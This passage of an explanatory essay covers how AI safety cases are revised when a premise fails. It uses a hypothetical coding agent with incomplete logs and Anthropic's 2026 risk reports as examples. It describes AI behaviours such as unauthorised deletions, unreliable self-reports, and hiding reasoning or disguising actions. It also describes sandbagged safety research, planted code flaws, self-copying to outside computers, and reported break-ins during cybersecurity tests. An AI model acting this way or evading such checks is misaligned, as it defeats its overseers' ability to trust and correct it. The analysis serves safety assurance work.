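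I. J. Good's measure would predict this difference. A harmless model will seldom say that it is causing harm, so an admission is strong evidence of harm. A denial is weak evidence, because harmless and harmful models are both likely to produce one. The company should therefore take it seriously if its coding agent reports deleting something it shouldn't have, but give little weight to the agent's assurance that it hasn't.

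When a model gives two answers that contradict each other, at least one is false, which refutes the general premise that its reports are true. When nobody can check a report, the experiments still weaken it as evidence, because they show that a model's statements can change with the wording of the question or with what the model has already done. Similarly, *Beyond Training* (2026) says that current evidence does not show that written reasoning accurately records the underlying computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish measurements of this accuracy alongside four other indicators, and notes that at least one leading developer has already disclosed each of the five.

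Claims about how a model's actions respond to changes in its situation have held up better, because they don't require anyone to believe what the model says. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns in between. For a company whose coding agent works for hours at a time, this result suggests repeating the rule about deletions just before each command that could break it, rather than relying on an instruction from the start of the job.

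## How a safety argument is revised when a premise fails

Anthropic believed that its test environments had no route to the internet, and after the break-ins its staff could identify that belief as the false one. The false belief is often harder to identify. Suppose the company with the coding agent compares its test logs with the database's record of changes and finds a command in the record that is missing from the logs. The command is harmless, a slow rebuild of an index, but it should appear in both. The company expected the two to match because it believed that the logging software captures every command, that the database's record is accurate, that both files cover the same test runs, and that only the agent used the test database. At least one of these beliefs is false, but the mismatch doesn't show which.

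### Which premise to blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because she needs other assumptions, for example about her instruments, to get a prediction from it. If premises A, B, C and D together entail a prediction and the prediction fails, all that follows is:

*not-A or not-B or not-C or not-D*

Fifteen combinations of true and false premises fit that result, since the failure excludes only the one where all four are true. Duhem thought physicists have to choose among them by good sense.

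In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to everything people believe, including logic. He wrote that people can hold any statement true "come what may" if they make drastic enough changes to their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision. A company can therefore make a premise incorrigible by always blaming something else when evidence contradicts it. It could insist that its logging software is perfect and the database's record is wrong, and then that the backup that agrees with the record is wrong too. No evidence would overturn the premise, but the company's refusal to give it up would give nobody else a reason to believe it.

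Blaming something else is sometimes right, though. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed from the theory's prediction, by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory of general relativity explained the difference in 1915.

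Probabilities can help a reviewer decide which premise to blame for a mismatch. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 that the logging software captures everything and 0.98 that the database's record is accurate. She treats these premises as independent and has no doubts about the other two. If a mismatch is equally likely whichever premise is false, seeing one lowers her credence in the logging software, which she already trusted less, to about 0.07, but her credence in the record only to 0.91.

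### Giving up as little as possible

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision in 1985. Alchourrón, a legal theorist, and Makinson, a logician, had been asking what remains of a legal code when a legislature repeals something that follows from several of its rules together. A person whose beliefs conflict with new information faces the same problem. On their theory, she should first give up just enough of her beliefs to remove the conflict, and then add the new information.

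The company can remove the conflict by dropping any one of its four premises and keeping the other three. If it has no reason to drop one rather than another, the cautious course is to keep only what all four options have in common. But each premise is missing from one of the options, so the company would lose all four.

To avoid this, the company needs to rank its beliefs by *entrenchment*, roughly how unwilling it is to give each one up. If the premise about the logging software ranks lowest, the company drops it and keeps the rest. When one belief entails another, the second must be at least as entrenched as the first, because nobody can consistently give up the second and keep the first. Probability obeys a similar rule, but a conjunction of 100 premises may be far less probable than any one of them. The conjunction is still as entrenched as the least entrenched premise, so the ranking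 doesn't reflect how small doubts about many premises add up.

The theory also fits safety decisions badly in other ways. In its original form, people always accept new information, but in practice an alarm can be false. More seriously, the rule of giving up as little as possible suits someone whose main aim is to avoid losing information. If the company's most entrenched belief is that its agent is safe, the rule gives it no reason to drop that belief because of the incomplete logs. The logs no longer support the belief but don't contradict it, and the theory doesn't represent which beliefs people hold because of others.

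The computer scientist Jon Doyle had already built a program that kept such a record. His truth maintenance system, published in 1979, stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew a belief when no good reason for it remained. A safety case needs this kind of revision because its purpose is to give reasons.

### How a defeater spreads

Assurance 2.0 software marks each claim in a safety argument as true, false or unsupported. When people confirm a defeater, which is an objection to a claim, the software marks that claim as unsupported, not false. It does this because Bloomfield and Rushby require the lower claims together to entail the claim above them. If a lower claim fails, the one above may still be true, but the argument no longer shows that it is. Each claim further up then loses its support too, including the top one.

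In the running example, an engineer confirms that the logging software drops any command that takes more than a minute. The marks change as follows:

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The logs record every command | True | Unsupported |
| The agent completed 10,000 tasks without an unauthorised deletion | True | Unsupported |
| The agent is not disposed to make one | True | Unsupported |
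| The deployed weights match the tested weights | True | True |
| The agent's accounts lack the right to delete | True | True |
| The agent will not delete production data without authorisation | True | Unsupported |

The missing command shows that the claim in the first row is false, not just unsupported. The claims above it lose their support either way, because they need it to be true. For the top claim, the difference affects what the company does next. Nobody has found an unauthorised deletion, so the company has no reason yet to retrain the agent, but it can no longer rely on this argument to keep the agent running.

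Fixing the logging software will not restore the argument, because the old logs still lack the slow commands. The company could rerun the 10,000 tasks, or it could recover the missing commands from the database's record and check each one, if it trusts that record. It could also rebuild the argument so that the top claim depends only on the permissions. The new argument would not need the logs, but it would need the side-claim that nothing else deletes data on the agent's behalf. An employee who runs the agent's scripts would make that side-claim false.

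A failed premise can undermine several parts of a safety argument at once. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an argument may not be a true tree, because one claim can support several others. They also want engineers to build safety cases largely from "theories", which are ready-made subarguments on standard topics, ideally certified in advance. This saves work and lets experts examine each subargument thoroughly. But a mistake in one theory affects every safety case that uses it, so somebody has to keep a list of those cases.

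### Deciding in advance when to reopen a case

*Defeater Cards* recommends documenting defeaters, and one practical reason to do so is that a company cannot easily reconsider a doubt if nobody remembers why it was dismissed. The company may have dismissed the worry about long commands because it thought no test command took more than a few seconds. If an engineer had written that down, the company would have seen from the slow index rebuild at once that the reason was wrong.

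Safety cases also go out of date without anyone making a mistake. A fixed expiry date is a crude way to deal with this. The company might let its permissions review expire after a week, but an administrator can grant a new permission an hour after the review. For such changes, it is better to tie validity to events, such as a new model, a new tool, a change to any account, or a command missing from the logs. An expiry date is still useful as a backstop for events that nobody notices.

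It helps to choose the conditions before anything has happened. Once the logs turn out to be incomplete, everyone knows what they would lose by no longer using the agent, and this can influence how serious they judge the problem to be. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for a condition of this kind, and Anthropic included a section called "Observations that could change our risk assessment" in a risk update in April 2026. Anthropic also recorded in the update's list of changes that it had narrowed an earlier claim, which lets readers judge the change. It now says only that it sees a way to fix the alignment failures it had identified in one model, Mythos Preview, not necessarily all future ones.

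Under its policy, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an update when it releases a new model or within 30 days of realising that an internal model requires one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that three to six months is a long time when new models appear every two months. The updates partly address this objection if they re-examine the old premises as well as adding the new model's test scores.

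Dynamic safety cases connect the argument to the running system. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed them in 2015, and others have since adapted the idea to frontier AI. Engineers attach a measurable indicator and a threshold to a premise, and when the indicator crosses the threshold, software alerts the people responsible for that part of the argument. For example, the company could have a program send the database a harmless command every hour and check that the command appears in the log. If it is missing, the software marks the premise as unsupported, and the gate in front of the database stops accepting deletions until someone has investigated.

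This would work only with the right command. A ten-second command would appear in the log every time, so it would never expose the fact that the software drops commands longer than a minute. The link between an indicator and its premise is therefore another premise, which can fail in the same way. An indicator also cannot cover a premise that nobody has written down. Automatic checks work well for detecting changes in known conditions, but people still have to notice what the argument left out.

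### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The report addresses three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is the most explicit. Anthropic defines a computation in a model as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave). A computation can meet this definition even if no one can observe it.

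Anthropic measures the risk as the total expected unprevented catastrophic harm from such computations. It separates engineered misalignment from misalignment that arises naturally, and lists eight pathways by which the natural kind could lead to catastrophe. It then divides the risk from those pathways into three parts: known misalignment, pervasive unknown misalignment, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Each part is the probability of the misalignment multiplied by the harm expected if it occurs and the fraction of that harm that would go unprevented.

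thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, and for that reason they carry no information about any particular model. Eight further claims supply the content:

| Claim | What Anthropic says |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are *unlikely* to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is *low* |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is *very unlikely* |
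| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is *low*, with less confidence than in Claim 3 |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or unknown context-dependent misalignment is *likely* to be mitigated |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is *somewhat likely* to be mitigated |
| 7 | The threat modelling is *sufficient* |
| 8 | Risk from engineered misalignment is *low* |

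The hedges are useful because they show where Anthropic thinks its argument is weakest. Claim 6 is rightly stated less confidently than Claim 5. If misalignment is pervasive and still unknown, it has escaped every check so far, so people can hardly count on stopping the harm. thezvi rejects Claim 6 for this reason, though he concedes that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the argument's other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It hasn't seen severe pervasive misalignment in its models and infers that there probably isn't any. That inference works only if the models are bad at hiding misalignment. The evidence is that, in tests, they do poorly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and acting selectively. Anthropic lists the possibility that it has misjudged these covert capabilities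 among the argument's limitations. A reviewer shouldn't treat the eight claims as independent, because a confirmed defeater of Claim 1, in the terms of Assurance 2.0, would leave several of them unsupported at once.

This starting point differs from the one Anthropic used earlier in the year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises the earlier argument in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026). The first claim in that argument was that any model trained under Anthropic's standard practices in the near future was relatively unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The later Claim 1 is about abilities instead of goals. Abilities are easier to test, but a premise about what a model cannot do will probably stop being true sooner than one about its goals.

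Claim 7 is a completeness claim, like the side-claim that a list of hazards leaves nothing out. The eight pathways include deliberately weak safety research, hidden flaws in code that would help a later model, and a model copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic's case for the list is essentially that it thought hard about what could go wrong and found good answers for each item. thezvi considers the list useful but insufficient. A student who has seen the exam questions in advance can do well without knowing the subject, and in his view dealing with eight known threats is likewise little evidence of safety against an unexpected one, unless the eight are a sample that Anthropic had not prepared for. He also objects that the threat model leaves out incidental harm, which an AI system causes while pursuing something else. The threat model also excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes.

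Anthropic also says that its assessment covers only existing models, and that relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Before a new model's internal release, most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in ability. The evidence has become less informative there, though no premise has turned out false.

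### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, which it numbers autonomy threat model 1, from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) wrongly reports that the rating rose for "Threat Model 2", which it describes as covering smaller hazards than Threat Model 1. Anthropic's threat model 2 is automated research. The harm Anthropic has in mind from misalignment is also catastrophic, even when it begins with a model tampering with an organisation's systems.

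It is less clear which premise the incidents defeated. In a later document about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". But the August report, in a passage that thezvi quotes, says that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Anthropic lost some confidence in one supporting premise, that a model would not become severely misaligned unless someone trained it to be. Otherwise, it left the argument mostly unchanged and revised the conclusion.

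When people know that a set of premises contains a mistake but not where it is, which is Duhem's problem, they should trust the conclusion less even before they find the mistake. They still need to look for it, because engineers can't work out what to repair from doubt about the conclusion alone. The most obvious suspect is the premise that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it found the first break-ins only when an announcement by OpenAI prompted it to look.

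The total risk includes the risk from engineered misalignment, so it cannot be smaller than that part. Claim 8 rates that part as "low", and thezvi points out that the total then cannot be "very low", whatever the other claims establish. Anthropic may not have meant the words so exactly, but if they have no fixed meaning, it is hard to say what evidence would change the rating from one to the other. Thezvi himself would rate the risk as "medium". He had expected stronger arguments, so reading Anthropic's made him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

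The August report contains a clearer correction in its section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". The section also discloses a gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping with such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and affected contractors' chats. Anyone who assumed in February that the filters covered those chats was wrong, and learning of the gap would have been enough to show it. The February rating may have been justified by what people knew at the time, but that justification was defeasible.

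### When the developer changes the standard

A company whose system fails to meet a standard can fix the system, withdraw it or change the standard. Changing the standard is the easiest option, and critics accused Anthropic of doing this in 2026, when it issued version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. Earlier versions relied on a series of increasingly strict safety levels and commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will first do that". Version 3 largely replaces these with a requirement to make a strong argument that the risk is acceptable.

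thezvi thinks this removes most of the policy's force. The safety levels were supposed to tie Anthropic's hands, so that it would have to take an expensive precaution or admit that it hadn't. Under the new version, nothing automatically blocks a release, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time. It promises a good argument, he writes, but "They decide what is a good argument." A developer that badly wants to release a model can always write a safety case that convinces itself. He also notes that Anthropic withdrew its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models.

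Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reviews two and a half years under the old policy. The company says the old policy led it to build better safeguards, such as the classifiers that block dangerous requests about weapons, but other parts of the plan did not work out as it hoped. It considers some safeguards difficult for one company to achieve alone. It also argues that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses to add protections while less careful rivals carry on. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic maintains that the new version preserves the old one's main purposes, including pressure to reduce risk and a chance to try out safety practices, but thezvi disagrees.

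The argument about rivals may be right, but it concerns whether to release a model, not whether the model is safe. A hospital may have good reason to use a risky drug when every alternative is worse, but the drug is still just as risky. Version 3 allows for this distinction, since Anthropic says it will report both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add to a world in which competitors' models exist. A developer keeps its safety claim open to correction if it says that its model is dangerous and explains why it is releasing it anyway, but not if it lowers the threshold until the model counts as safe.

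The August report also reworded two thresholds, one for automated research and one for new biological weapons. The second now applies only to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about models that help in other ways. He expects developers to redefine a threshold whenever a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it whenever the danger is obvious. He would rather they honoured the threshold even when it looks silly. But he doesn't want rules that nobody can relax, because then developers would never agree to strict ones. He would therefore demand much stronger reasons for relaxing a rule when a release is waiting on the change.

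### Correction and rationalisation

Le Verrier changed an assumption to save a theory he wanted to keep, which people also do when they rationalise. His proposals were respectable because he said where to look, so astronomers could find out that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

The company can apply the same test to its response to the incomplete logs. It might claim that the missing commands were all harmless index rebuilds, which may be wishful thinking, but it can check that claim against the database's record within a day. It might instead reply that missing commands don't matter because the test results are "directionally informative". No comparison could count against this reply, so it protects the argument without supporting it.

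The test is harder to apply to a change of standard, which isn't a prediction. A reviewer can ask whether the developer would have made the same change if its model had passed. For example, if a threshold counts harmless index rebuilds as deletions, the developer has a reason to rewrite it whatever its agent's score. The developer may be right about this flaw even if it found the flaw only on the day its agent failed, but the reviewer should then check whether it looked equally hard for flaws that let the agent pass.

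The August report meets these standards only in part. Anthropic raised one rating and reopened an old one, and neither change made the company look better. But it didn't name the premise behind the first change or explain what it would do differently at "low" than at "very low". For one pathway, flaws that a model plants in code, Anthropic wrote that mitigation should be possible and that it would invest the necessary resources "if required". thezvi asks when this would be required and what Anthropic would then have to do.

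An outside reviewer can also make a revision easier to judge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but found that the argument didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR reviewed the report twice, once as it stood on 27 April and once with the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained in an appendix how the two reviews differed, so readers can check whether the changes met the objection. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.
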